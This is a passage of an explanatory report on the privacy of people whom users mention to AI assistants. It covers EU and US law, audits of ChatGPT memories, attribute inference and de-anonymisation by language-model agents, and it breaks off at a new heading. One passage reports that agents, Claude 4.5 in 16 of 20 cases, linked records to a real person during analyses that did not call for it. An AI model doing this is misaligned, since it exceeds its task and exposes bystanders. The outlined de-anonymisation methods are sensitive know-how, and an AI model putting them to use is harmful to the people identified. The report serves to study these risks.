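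The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) requires a marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them, and then to check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. PwC's *ECJ* adds that the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless there is consent or another exception applies, and that it can't rely on the rules that usually shield companies that host users' material.

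Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* interprets the ruling as applying to other platforms with user content, because it defines controllers broadly. Woods (2025) notes that others question how far it applies to different situations. The ruling is useful for thinking about assistants because it shows that a company can be responsible for what one person supplies about another. The checks it requires don't transfer well to assistants, because the CJEU tied them to publication and a private chat publishes nothing. If an assistant had to verify consent before accepting a remark about someone's health, the woman with the violent partner would need his permission to mention his drinking.

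Regulators have concentrated on training. On 17 November 2026, Belgium's data-protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), published a decision about an app for creating personalised chatbots. In *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, it accepted that the company could train on ordinary conversations to make its answers more coherent and relevant, partly because users could reasonably expect this. For sensitive data, including data from which someone could infer a person's health, the company needed the user's explicit consent. It has four months to comply and then faces penalties of up to €2,000 a day. This reasoning doesn't extend to Ben, because he has no reason to expect anything of an app he doesn't use and the user can't consent for him.

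Ireland's Data Protection Commission addressed non-users directly in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December. When a user connects an agent to email or private messages, the people who write to that user are unlikely to know. Several companies had planned to train models on data from such messages, but agreed not to after the commission told them that this would seriously intrude on both users and non-users and would break the GDPR. The statement protects someone who messages Ben's manager, but it doesn't address what she herself types about Ben or what an assistant remembers for her without any training.

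The law may also become more favourable to providers. In September 2026, noyb's *AI* described a leaked draft proposal from Ireland, which was then chairing meetings of EU governments. The campaign group, which opposes the draft, said it would put AI companies' interest in profit ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights. Such a change would affect users less than the people they mention, because users can at least switch memory off.

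### American state laws

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but roughly twenty states have their own privacy laws. California's law lets residents ask what a large business has collected about them, and its definition of personal information includes inferences used to build a profile. But the version that voters approved in 2020 limits deletion to information the business collected from the person making the request. Ben's timetable came from his manager, so he could ask to see it but not to have it deleted. A business may also refuse deletion to protect another consumer's free speech, which is close to Volokh's point.

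Virginia's 2021 law lets people have a company delete the data it holds about them, including data it got from other sources. But the law doesn't protect people acting in an employment context, so it might exclude Ben but cover the father on warfarin.

### Finding the right Ben

If Ben does suspect something and asks a provider under the GDPR for everything it holds about him, the provider would have to search other people's private conversations. What it could find would depend on what he tells it.

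| What Ben gives the provider | What it could search for | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| His first name | Every chat that mentions a Ben | He receives details about other Bens |
| His full name and workplace | Chats that contain both | It misses his manager's chats, which just say "Ben" |
| His manager's email address | Her account | He learns that she uses the assistant and what she typed |

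A model could do better than a word search by comparing jobs, places and dates. But it would have to read many conversations that have nothing to do with Ben, and to answer such requests quickly the provider would want a permanent index of everyone its users had mentioned. That index would be much closer to the file that critics of the collection fear than anything in the manager's account. The GDPR doesn't require such an index. Under Article 11, a controller that has no need to identify someone doesn't have to gather extra information just to answer a request, unless the person supplies enough to make identification possible.

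A request is more dangerous when it includes enough information to identify the person making it. The violent partner knows his wife's email address, her birthday and the names of their children, so he could identify himself in her chats far more convincingly than Ben could in his manager's. If he asked what data the provider held about him, a full answer would reveal that she was planning to leave. Under the GDPR, a copy of someone's data must not harm the rights of others, which would justify a refusal. But if the provider refused only when it had found something, he could infer from the refusal that she had talked about him. To prevent this, the provider would have to give everyone, including Ben, the same uninformative reply, much as the NSA did to the activists in *Halkin*.

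Erasure seems safer because the provider wouldn't have to show Ben anything. The provider would still have to find the right remarks, and the manager may notice the deletion when her next rota puts him down for a Tuesday morning. The GDPR also lets a controller refuse erasure where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression. A provider could instead agree not to save anything more about Ben, but it would have to keep enough information to recognise him.

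Ben's one way to avoid the search is to send his request to the garden centre. The household exemption doesn't cover his manager's work, so the garden centre is responsible for the staff data it keeps in an assistant. It knows which Ben he is, and his manager can find the three remarks by searching her own account. The father on warfarin has no such option, because his daughter is probably exempt and the provider can't tell him from anybody else's father.

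## How much about other people is stored

People mentioned in chats can rarely find out what is stored about them, so the evidence comes from users who have given researchers their own ChatGPT histories. The largest audit of saved memories is *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (2026) by Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University. It examined histories from more than 1,200 people, of whom 766 had at least one saved memory, and found 12,112 memories in total. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, labelled the kinds of information each memory contained, including personal data, health, passwords, money and information about people other than the user.

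About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than the user's preferences, projects or working habits, such as a liking for bullet points. But 703 (5.8%) identified real people other than the user. These memories belonged to 205 users, more than a quarter of those with any memories. The details stored included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, how former partners behaved and what co-workers thought of the user.

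The label depends on whether a memory identifies someone, not on whether it could harm them. "Colleague Ben is unavailable on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday mornings" would probably count because it names Ben. "One colleague avoids bananas and tomatoes" might not, although it is just as useful to someone trying to work out what illness Ben has.

### One memory in seventeen, one user in four

The 5.8% figure is fair evidence that ChatGPT mostly remembers things about its users. However, more than a quarter of users with memories had something stored about another person. This second figure is a better guide to how widespread the problem is, because what an account stores about someone can affect that person no matter how many unrelated memories it also holds.

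The figures differ so much because each user has many memories, about 16 on average in this group. If each memory had a 5.8% chance of being about someone else, a user with 16 memories would have roughly a 62% chance of having at least one such memory. In fact, 27% of users had one, so these memories were concentrated in fewer accounts than chance would suggest. One reason is that some users have far more memories than others, and 189 of the 766 had fewer than three. Another may be that some users talk about their families or staff much more than others.

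The 205 affected users had an average of 3.4 such memories each. Aggregation requires several remarks about the same person, but the audit doesn't report whether each user's memories concern one person or several.

The share of users whose assistant has saved a note about someone else is also likely to grow over time. The longer a person uses an assistant, the more chances it has to save such a note, even if it remains equally selective.

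Dash and colleagues studied the 2,050 memories from 80 users and found a similar gap for other kinds of information. In the table, the figures on mentioned persons and on crises come from Garimella, and the rest from Dash and colleagues. The last column covers only users who had memories.

| What the memory contains | Share of memories | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Details identifying a mentioned person | 5.8% | 27% |
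| Crises, addiction, domestic violence, money troubles and similar subjects | 0.7% | 6% |
| Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Health, religion and the other subjects in Article 9 | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

The memories counted as psychological are less intimate overall than the label suggests. Some are revealing, such as one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But the category covers anything a person wants, intends, feels, believes or knows, and 73% of its memories expressed desires, which include preferences. A note that someone wants short answers could therefore count as psychological in one audit and mundane in the other.

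Dash and colleagues treat memory as a portrait of the user, and their categories don't separate information about the user from information about other people. Names were among the most common kinds of personal data they found, but a name could be the user's, a daughter's or a colleague's. Their 28% figure therefore can't be used to check Garimella's 5.8%.

### How the labels change the results

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* apparently covers the same donors as Garimella's audit, since both report 766 people with memories. It has only 7,051 entries, probably because it groups memories by conversation, and it reports health information in 41% of those entries. Dash and colleagues' figures imply about 4% for their users, and Garimella counted 23 memories with medical records, or 0.2%.

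Most of this difference comes from definitions. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* counts a user's age, sex or occupation as health information if the user gave it as background to a health question, and such details made up 62% of its health entries. The labelling model also gave 82% of all entries its lowest risk score, meaning no privacy risk, so it must have given that score to more than half of the entries it labelled as health disclosures. The 41% figure alone would give a much more alarming impression.

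Labelling errors also matter more for rare categories. Two members of Dash and colleagues' team labelled 100 memories for personal data by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model, GPT-4o, only 74% of the time. Garimella used a newer model, GPT-5, but reports no comparable test and says the results "may not be fully correct". If GPT-5 wrongly flagged 3% of the memories that weren't about other people, those errors would account for about 340 of the 703. It could also have missed some memories that were about other people. The 5.8% is therefore best treated as a first estimate, as Garimella presents it.

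Fiction is one likely source of errors. In the data from Dash and colleagues, a user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting job than travel writer. ChatGPT saved a memory that the named person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. A model given only this memory could easily mistake the character for a real person.

The audits agree much more closely that users rarely ask the AI to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found that users had requested 4.6% of entries, Dash and colleagues found 4%, and Garimella found signs of a request in 0.6% of cases. Garimella's figure may be lower because it came from a different method than the word search used in the other two audits. None of the audits gives a separate figure for memories about people whom users mention.

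### Whose histories, and which version of memory

The donors in all these studies were people who take paid tasks online. Garimella's lived in countries including India, Brazil and Pakistan, while those in the study by Dash and colleagues were mostly American or European. Dash's donors came from a larger group of 300 recruited for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026). To join that group, people needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so occasional users are missing. People whose chat history mentioned an affair or a family crisis may also have been less willing to donate it, which would make the results understate how much sensitive information is stored.

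The donated histories come only from ChatGPT and end in early 2026, when its saved memories were separate notes that researchers could count. The newer version keeps a broader summary, updated by a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming". One sentence of that summary might combine what used to be five notes, so a rate per memory would no longer be very informative.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026 for *FORGETMENOT*. They invented two users, held conversations in their names and then questioned the assistants about them. The assistants stored details about family, relationships and health. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored, so audits that count only saved notes may miss some of what an assistant has stored. With only two users, both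 invented, the study can't measure how often real people talk about others.

Garimella also estimated how easily someone could identify the users. Of the 577 users with at least three memories, 83% were at medium risk and 13 people were at high risk, for example because their memories combined a name with an address. The audit has no such estimate for the people users mention, whose risk depends on how the user describes them. Once someone knows who the user is, "the user's wife" identifies one person. "Colleague Ben" probably does too in a small garden centre, but "a friend" could mean many people.

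### What people disclose in full chat logs

Saved memories cover only a small part of what people type. Dash and colleagues found that even in conversations where ChatGPT saved something, only about one user message in eleven led to a memory, while the rest stayed in the chat log.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined 1.24 million messages from complete ChatGPT histories and found personal information in 34.5% of them. People disclosed it at a fairly steady rate throughout their histories. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52% of the messages with personal information.

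The researchers sorted these messages into 20 categories. Family life and relationships accounted for about 4% of the messages with personal information, or roughly 17,000. This figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of how much users say about other people. Each message went into only one category, so a question about a brother's diagnosis could come under health, and a complaint about Ben's absences under work. The family category would also include users who wrote only about their own loneliness in a marriage.

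*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) found private data in only 8% of 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Users had shared these conversations through public links, so they had probably left out many of the most personal ones. The study counts family details and information about minors as private data, but groups both with the user's own job and education in a "profile" category. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the final quarter, which suggests that people become less careful as they go on.

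Disclosure has probably increased as well. Karnam and colleagues followed their 300 donors' histories from December 2022 to January 2026 and found that, over time, people revealed personal data more often and revealed more kinds of it. Studies from the first years of ChatGPT may therefore understate how much users disclose now.

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), one of those early studies, paid more attention to the people users mentioned than most later ones did. It examined 200 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had chosen to publish, and found personal data in 106. The researchers called the disclosure of other people's data "common" when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients. One user, for example, pasted in emails about complaints over their living conditions and asked what to do next. The paper doesn't report how many of the 106 conversations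 contained other people's data.

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. They found identifying information in 48% of the conversations where users wanted a translation and 16% of those where they wanted help editing code. Even tasks like these can reveal personal information because people paste in whole documents, and a letter or an email often concerns somebody else. One user, a journalist, pasted in WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article.

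WildChat is less useful for studying what builds up in one user's record. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that it isn't representative of ChatGPT users and that sensitive details remained after its creators tried to remove them. Its users also knew they were sharing their chats, which may have made them more guarded. Conversations from the same person can be identified only by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 677,000 conversations for this reason and still advised caution about results for individual users.

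### Research on interdependent privacy

Privacy researchers use the term interdependent privacy for situations where one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. The idea is older than chatbots. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a phone user who uploads a contact list and of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that collected data about the Facebook friends of people who had taken a survey.

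The earlier research helps explain why considerate people still disclose so much about others. Hussain and colleagues describe a framework by Kamleitner and Mitchell in which a person must realise that they are passing on data, recognise that somebody else has an interest in it and respect that interest. Ben's manager may not get past the first step because she may not know that the application is saving a note about him. Hussain and colleagues also cite an experiment by Franz and Benlian in which people disclosed less about others when they were more aware of the consequences. Showing a notice before the assistant saves a note about Ben might have a similar effect.

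Few researchers have applied the idea to people whom users only mention to an assistant. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when an assistant built for one user involves other people. Of the 123 roles they recorded for these people, 56 were for people who used the assistant together, and only eight, from six studies, were for people present only as information. The review doesn't include the memory audits, so it somewhat understates the research on people who are only mentioned, but the imbalance is large.

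*IDP-Bench* tests whether models can detect the other people in a piece of data. Hussain and colleagues gave eight freely available models 97 short scenarios involving data such as group photos and shared calendars. Six of the models correctly classified the data as belonging to several people more than 90% of the time. This was true in every scenario, so a model could score well by always answering yes. When the models had to identify the other people affected, seven of the eight scored below 74%. The models came from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so current models may do better. A provider that wanted to count the people its users mention would need a model that identifies them reliably.

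### One person in several users' records

Nobody has published figures on how many different people a typical user's record mentions, how many notes it holds about each of them, or how often those notes are true. Dash and colleagues found that 77% of ChatGPT memories stated or closely paraphrased what the user had written, so ChatGPT usually records users' statements faithfully. But a faithful note about another person is still wrong if the user was mistaken about them.

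The most important missing figure is how often several users' records concern the same person, since a provider could combine them. A rough calculation suggests that such overlap could be common. Suppose 150 people know Ben well enough to mention him. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people worldwide. If Ben's acquaintances are typical, about 20 of them use it in a given week, though it is unknown how many ever mention him.

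The existing audits could not have answered this question. A few hundred donors spread across countries with some two billion inhabitants are very unlikely to include two people who know the same Ben. Even if they did, the researchers would have trouble noticing, because the software that processed the donated histories replaced names with generic placeholders, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. This protects the people mentioned but removes the best clue for linking one user's Ben to another's.

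A provider has enough users to measure how many people's histories mention the same person, but it would have to match people across private accounts, which would be intrusive. Researchers could do this on a small scale by recruiting the entire staff of one business and counting how many of their histories mention each colleague. Each employee could then consent both as a user and as someone their colleagues talk about.

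## What can be inferred from harmless facts

To learn about Ben's illness from his manager's record, a reader has to connect the three remarks to one person and then work out something that none of them states. Researchers call these steps linkage and attribute inference.

Linkage is easy in this case because all three remarks are in one account and name Ben. It could still go wrong if the manager also has a nephew called Ben, and he is the one who avoids tomatoes. An assistant might then merge the two into a patient who doesn't exist. Linking the manager's record to another user's would be harder, since Ben's sister probably types "my brother" instead of his name.

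Attribute inference means working out an unstated fact about a person from other facts or text. It requires knowledge from outside the record, such as how often dialysis patients go to a clinic and which foods they limit. The manager may lack this knowledge, but a language model trained on medical text probably has it.

Researchers have paid little attention to either problem. Mireshghallah and Li's *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Only 5.8% dealt with inferring personal attributes and 0.2% with gathering scattered public facts about someone, although the typical victim of both is a bystander. Most of the rest concerned models memorising training data or ways to keep user data from leaking.

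### A few facts can single someone out

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result. The figure is less surprising given that an 80-year span contains about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date (2 × 365 × 80). If the residents of a ZIP code with 10,000 people were spread randomly across these combinations, about 84% would have a unique one. Philippe Golle later recalculated the national figure and got about 63%.

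Sweeney had already used a birth date, sex and ZIP code to find the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. The state had given researchers the hospital records of its employees without their names. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, which included those three facts alongside each voter's name. Six voters had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code.

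Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that tastes and habits can identify a person as well as a birth date can. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from nearly half a million customers, without names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Each customer had rated only a small fraction of the films, so hardly any two had similar lists. Someone who knew a few films a customer had rated, and roughly when, could often find that customer's whole list. The researchers' method gave more weight to films that few people had rated, and it accepted the best match only if the runner-up was clearly worse. They then matched some lists to public reviews on the film site IMDb.

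The attack once took expertise, but Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated it with AI agents given only plain instructions. They took 1,000 Netflix customers at a time and gave each method a few of one customer's ratings, with some ratings off by one star and dates off by up to three weeks. The table shows the share of customers each method found.

| Ratings known | Original method | GPT-5 agent | Claude 4.5 agent |
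|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56–60% | 79% | 53% |
| 4 | 91–92% | 95% | 97% |
| 8 | 98–99% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5 did much better than the original method only when it had two ratings, and Claude did slightly worse than that method in the same case. The main change is that the attacker no longer needs to be a computer scientist.

### Why privacy losses add up

Database researchers have worked on a related puzzle, the inference problem, since the 1970s. It arises when people can work out restricted information by combining answers they are allowed to see. Suppose the garden centre surveys its staff about their health and shows managers only totals. A manager asks how many of the 20 staff have regular hospital treatment, and the answer is three. She then asks about the 19 who work on Tuesday mornings, and the answer is two. Ben is the only person missing from the smaller group, so he must be the third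 patient.

Refusing questions about small groups wouldn't help, because groups of 19 and 20 include nearly the whole staff. The database could also refuse questions about nearly everyone, but in 1979 Dorothy Denning and her colleagues showed how to get around both rules by combining the answers to several questions about medium-sized groups. A database that kept track of earlier questions could block some of these combinations, but it couldn't account for what the manager had learned elsewhere or detect whether two managers were sharing answers.

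Privacy losses accumulate because each release of information makes some possibilities more likely than others, and readers can combine it with what they learned from earlier releases. If each release can at most double the odds of a correct guess about someone, one release is fairly harmless, but ten could multiply the odds by 1,024.

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard that Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much published statistics can depend on any one person's data. An organisation adds random noise to the statistics so that including any one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The epsilons of separate releases add up, so two releases with limits of e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ have a combined limit of e^(ε₁ + ε₂). To stay within a fixed total, known as a privacy budget, an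 organisation that publishes more has to add more noise to each release. A chat log has no such budget, because it keeps people's exact words without added noise.

The danger can also grow after the last release of data. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) cite legal scholar Paul Ohm's argument that data can seem anonymous when published and become identifiable later, as more outside information appears.

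### How three clues become a likely diagnosis

Ben's three remarks probably aren't equally strong clues, since many people dislike tomatoes and few are away on the same three mornings every week. The earlier calculation treated them as equal, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence, can account for the difference. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose again that one person in a thousand like Ben is on dialysis, which makes the odds 1 to 999. The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier the clue is for someone on dialysis than for someone who isn't. Let the ratio be 20 for the mornings, 15 for the foods and 10 for the limit on travel. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies them:

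new odds = (1 ÷ 999) × 20 × 15 × 10 = 3,000 ÷ 999, or about 3 to 1

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. The same calculation is easier to follow with a million people like Ben, of whom 1,000 are on dialysis. Suppose 80% of the patients and 4% of everyone else fit the timetable, 60% and 4% avoid the foods, and 70% and 7% can't travel for more than two days.

| What the reader knows | Matching people on dialysis | Matching people not on dialysis | Chance that Ben is on dialysis |
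|---|---|---|---|
| None of the remarks | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| The mornings | 800 | 39,960 | 2% |
| The mornings and the foods | 480 | 1,598 | 23% |
| All three | 336 | 112 | 75% |

Each clue rules out some dialysis patients but nearly all other people. A reader who guessed dialysis after one clue would be wrong 98% of the time, but after three clues would usually be right.

The result assumes that the clues are independent, so that among people who aren't on dialysis, those who fit the timetable are no more likely than others to have trouble travelling. That is doubtful, because someone who looks after a disabled parent three mornings a week would fit the timetable and also be unable to go away for long. If 35% of the 1,598 people who match the first two clues but aren't on dialysis can't travel, instead of 7%, about 559 of them would match all three clues, and the chance that Ben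 is on dialysis would be only 37.5%. If the travel limit were as common among these people as among dialysis patients, the chance would stay at 23%.

The starting odds matter as much as the clues. If Ben is young and only one person in 10,000 like him is on dialysis, the three clues together raise the chance to 23%. A reader who knows he has kidney disease might start at one in ten and end above 99%.

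### What language models infer from people's writing

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first extensive test of whether language models can make such inferences from ordinary text. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, read them, and labelled what they could tell about eight attributes, including age, location and income. They then asked nine models to guess the same attributes. In an example modelled on the real comments, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 correctly infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

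GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). The researchers estimate that the models needed about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that people needed. After a commercial tool removed places, names, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly 55% of the time, down from 86%.

These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and counted only labels they were at least "quite certain" of. A comment with no usable clue usually had no label, so a model couldn't get it wrong. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that real online activity is noisy and that an attacker doesn't always know which sensitive attributes it contains.

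Later work reports similar accuracy with longer and messier histories. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to infer age and sex from 93,591 real Reddit comments by 208 people. Their system was right about 85% of the time. When a person's whole history fit into a single prompt, GPT-4o alone was right 92% of the time, but their system showed which comments had led to each guess.

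The supporting comments typically made up about 3% of a person's history. A model given only those comments was right 52% of the time, compared with under 8% when given the same number of random comments. Much of the information therefore came from a few remarks, though the rest of the history probably helped too. For Ben, this suggests that the size of his manager's record matters less than whether it mentions his mornings.

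Zaman and Garimella tested the same ability on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then had an open model, Llama 3.3, guess each person's country, gender and age group. Its F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalize both wrong guesses and missed cases, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. When the model settled on the right answer, it typically needed only the first 5% of the history for country or gender, but 70% for age.

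Age and country are less sensitive than kidney disease, and only a few studies cover health. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used 240 invented conversations. The model's first guess was right 75% of the time for mental health attributes and 80% for social and economic ones. People often describe their mental health indirectly, so the model had to interpret what they meant. But these conversations were already about mental health, whereas Ben's manager was writing about a rota, a lunch and a trade fair.

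### Finding the person behind the text

Language models can also work out who wrote a text, which researchers call de-anonymisation. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each user. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

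The researchers also built a cheaper method for large numbers of people. One model summarises each person's posts, a search by meaning produces a shortlist of similar profiles, and stronger models choose the best candidate or none. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the method matched 45% of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right account among about 89,000. A version of the Netflix attack matched 0.1%.

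Their test on film forums shows the effect of accumulation most clearly. The researchers split each Reddit user's film comments into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision (nine in ten proposed matches correct), the method matched 3% of people whose two profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. Matching seems to keep improving with each shared detail, whereas a model may be able to guess someone's country after a handful of messages.

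Ko and colleagues tried web searches on search histories that the internet company AOL had published in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. They chose 40 histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, and an agent identified ten of the people. They also ran a controlled test with invented data, in which the agents sometimes linked records to a person during an ordinary analysis that didn't call for it. Claude 4.5 did so in 16 of 20 cases. Linking can therefore happen even when nobody is trying to identify anyone, which matters for an assistant asked only to help with a rota.

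Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models identified the person in about 48% of them by searching the web. Three open models could name between 15% and 28% without searching, using what they had learned in training. When the researchers masked names and similar details in a sample of 143 interviews, at least one model could still identify the person in 85% of them. The identifying detail was often an ordinary phrase, such as one that mentioned a job together with a project and a period of time.

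All these people had left traces online for a model to find. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%). There may be no web page that mentions the mornings or diet of a private person such as Ben, so a stranger who obtained the three remarks without his name might learn that somebody was ill but not who. His manager, his colleagues and the company's other customers who know him would find it much easier to identify him.

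### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess can hurt Ben as much as a right one. In the invented calculation, 112 of the 448 people who match all three remarks aren't on dialysis. If their employers passed them over for promotion because of the guess, they would lose the same opportunities as the patients. A wrong guess might also be harder to challenge, because Ben would have to explain where he goes on those mornings, and he may have good reasons to keep that private.

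High accuracy in the published tests doesn't make such errors rare. Suppose a model correctly classified 85% of dialysis patients and 85% of everyone else. In a group of a thousand people with one patient, it would probably flag the patient and about 150 others. Sex and marital status are easier to guess because each possible answer is common. Some tests also give the model three guesses and count it as right if any one is correct, which is how the mental health study reached 94%. That is a fair way to measure what has leaked, but a record that held all three guesses about Ben would contain at least two false ones.

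The same problem affects linkage, because the person someone is looking for may not be in the data at all. Lermen and colleagues express this in a formula:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of the people sought who are in the data. T is the share of those people whom the method matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is how often it names someone when the person sought is not in the data. With invented values of 50% for T and 1% for both M and F, about 98% of matches are correct if everyone sought is in the data. If only one person in a hundred is, two thirds of matches are wrong. A method can avoid this by giving no answer more often. Lermen and colleagues estimate that theirs could keep 90% of its matches correct even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but it would find only about 9% of the people who had one.

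Errors also fall more heavily on some people than on others. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it identified nobody aged 45 or over. Its explanations show that it treated technical questions as a sign that the writer was male, fluent English as a sign of an American and modern interests as a sign of youth. It could therefore misjudge the gender, nationality and age of an older woman who writes software in Pakistan. Collecting more of her messages might not help, since more technical questions would make the model more likely to classify her as male.

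Asking the model again may not help either. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) asked three models to judge people's personalities from interviews and compared the results with questionnaires those people had filled in. The strongest correlation was only 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers repeated the test with one model, it gave nearly the same scores each time, so its consistency was not a sign of accuracy.

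A model's stated confidence is more useful, but only for some models. Wen and Li found that 89% to 97% of high-confidence identifications were correct for the six strongest set-ups with web search. Without search, the share of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's very-high-confidence answers that were correct fell from 99% to 55%. When a model answered wrongly even though the right name had appeared in the search results, it usually named another specific person, so mistakes could also involve real strangers.

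Facts missing from the manager's record can also change the estimate a lot. If Ben looks after a child on those mornings, and people who aren't on dialysis are fifty times more likely to do so, knowing this would reduce the chance that he is on dialysis from 75% to about 6%.

### From people's own words to other people's descriptions

Nearly all of these results concern what people wrote or said about themselves. Lermen and colleagues say their method suits text "written by or about" someone, but they tested it on people's own posts and profiles. *InferPriv* (2026), one of several tests of inference inside memory systems, also has the model infer facts about the writer and tells it not to confuse the writer with relatives. The published accuracy figures therefore may not apply to Ben.

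Guesses about a person mentioned in a message are likely to be less accurate than guesses about its writer, partly because much of the information is in how the message is written. Spelling, slang and choice of subject all help a model guess the writer's age or home town. When Ben's manager writes about him, these clues are about her, and a model might even attribute her age or background to him.

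Such mix-ups happen. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested two models in virtual worlds with several users. When a model had a profile of the speaker but not of the person under discussion, about 29% of its answers were about the wrong person. When the models had both profiles, this fell to between 6% and 9%, but they also revealed far more about the right person. An assistant that kept a fuller file on Ben might therefore make fewer mistakes about him but reveal more.

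Users often state facts about other people that they would not think to state about themselves. On a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, posters commonly give the other person's age and sex, as in "my wife 42F". *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) used a language model to extract these details. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) used one to read posts about people drawn into the QAnon conspiracy movement and record how each was related to the poster. Models can therefore collect such facts from second-hand accounts, but neither study shows that they can infer an illness, which is much harder than extracting a stated age.

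People who know someone well may also notice things that the person wouldn't report. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) notes that psychologists use ratings by friends, relatives and co-workers for this reason. Ben might never write that he looks exhausted after his mornings away, but his manager can see it. She can't see the cause, so her descriptions are probably better evidence of his habits than of his health.

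Before language models, researchers tried such inference with lists of friends and contacts. *Privacy in Social Media* (2018) reviews methods that guess users' hidden attributes from their friends' profiles, since friends tend to be alike. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) studied "shadow profiles", which a social network could build about people who had never joined. The researchers simulated a network whose only information about these people was which users had them as contacts, and tried to predict their sexual orientation. A contact list contains much less information than the manager's sentences about Ben, but the network could combine many users' lists, while her assistant has only her account.

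## Whether minimising memory prevents unwanted combinations

The main difficulty with keeping less is that the software has to decide what to save before anyone knows which later notes will make it sensitive. In March, the assistant saved a note about Ben's mornings, two weeks before his manager mentioned bananas. In the invented calculation, the mornings alone put the chance that he is on dialysis at 2%, so a filter would have been right to let the note through. By April, the same note was part of a set that put the chance at 75%.

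The assistant could check its old notes for dangerous combinations whenever it adds a new note. But to spot the combination about Ben, it would have to guess that he may be ill, which is the guess the check is meant to prevent. Deleting the note about his mornings would also cause a problem, because the manager will need it for the next rota.

An assistant can use less information at four stages. It can save fewer or vaguer notes, remove the cues that link them, retrieve fewer notes for each request, or leave details out of its answer. Researchers have tested all four, mostly with invented users.

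### Secrets that no single conversation contains

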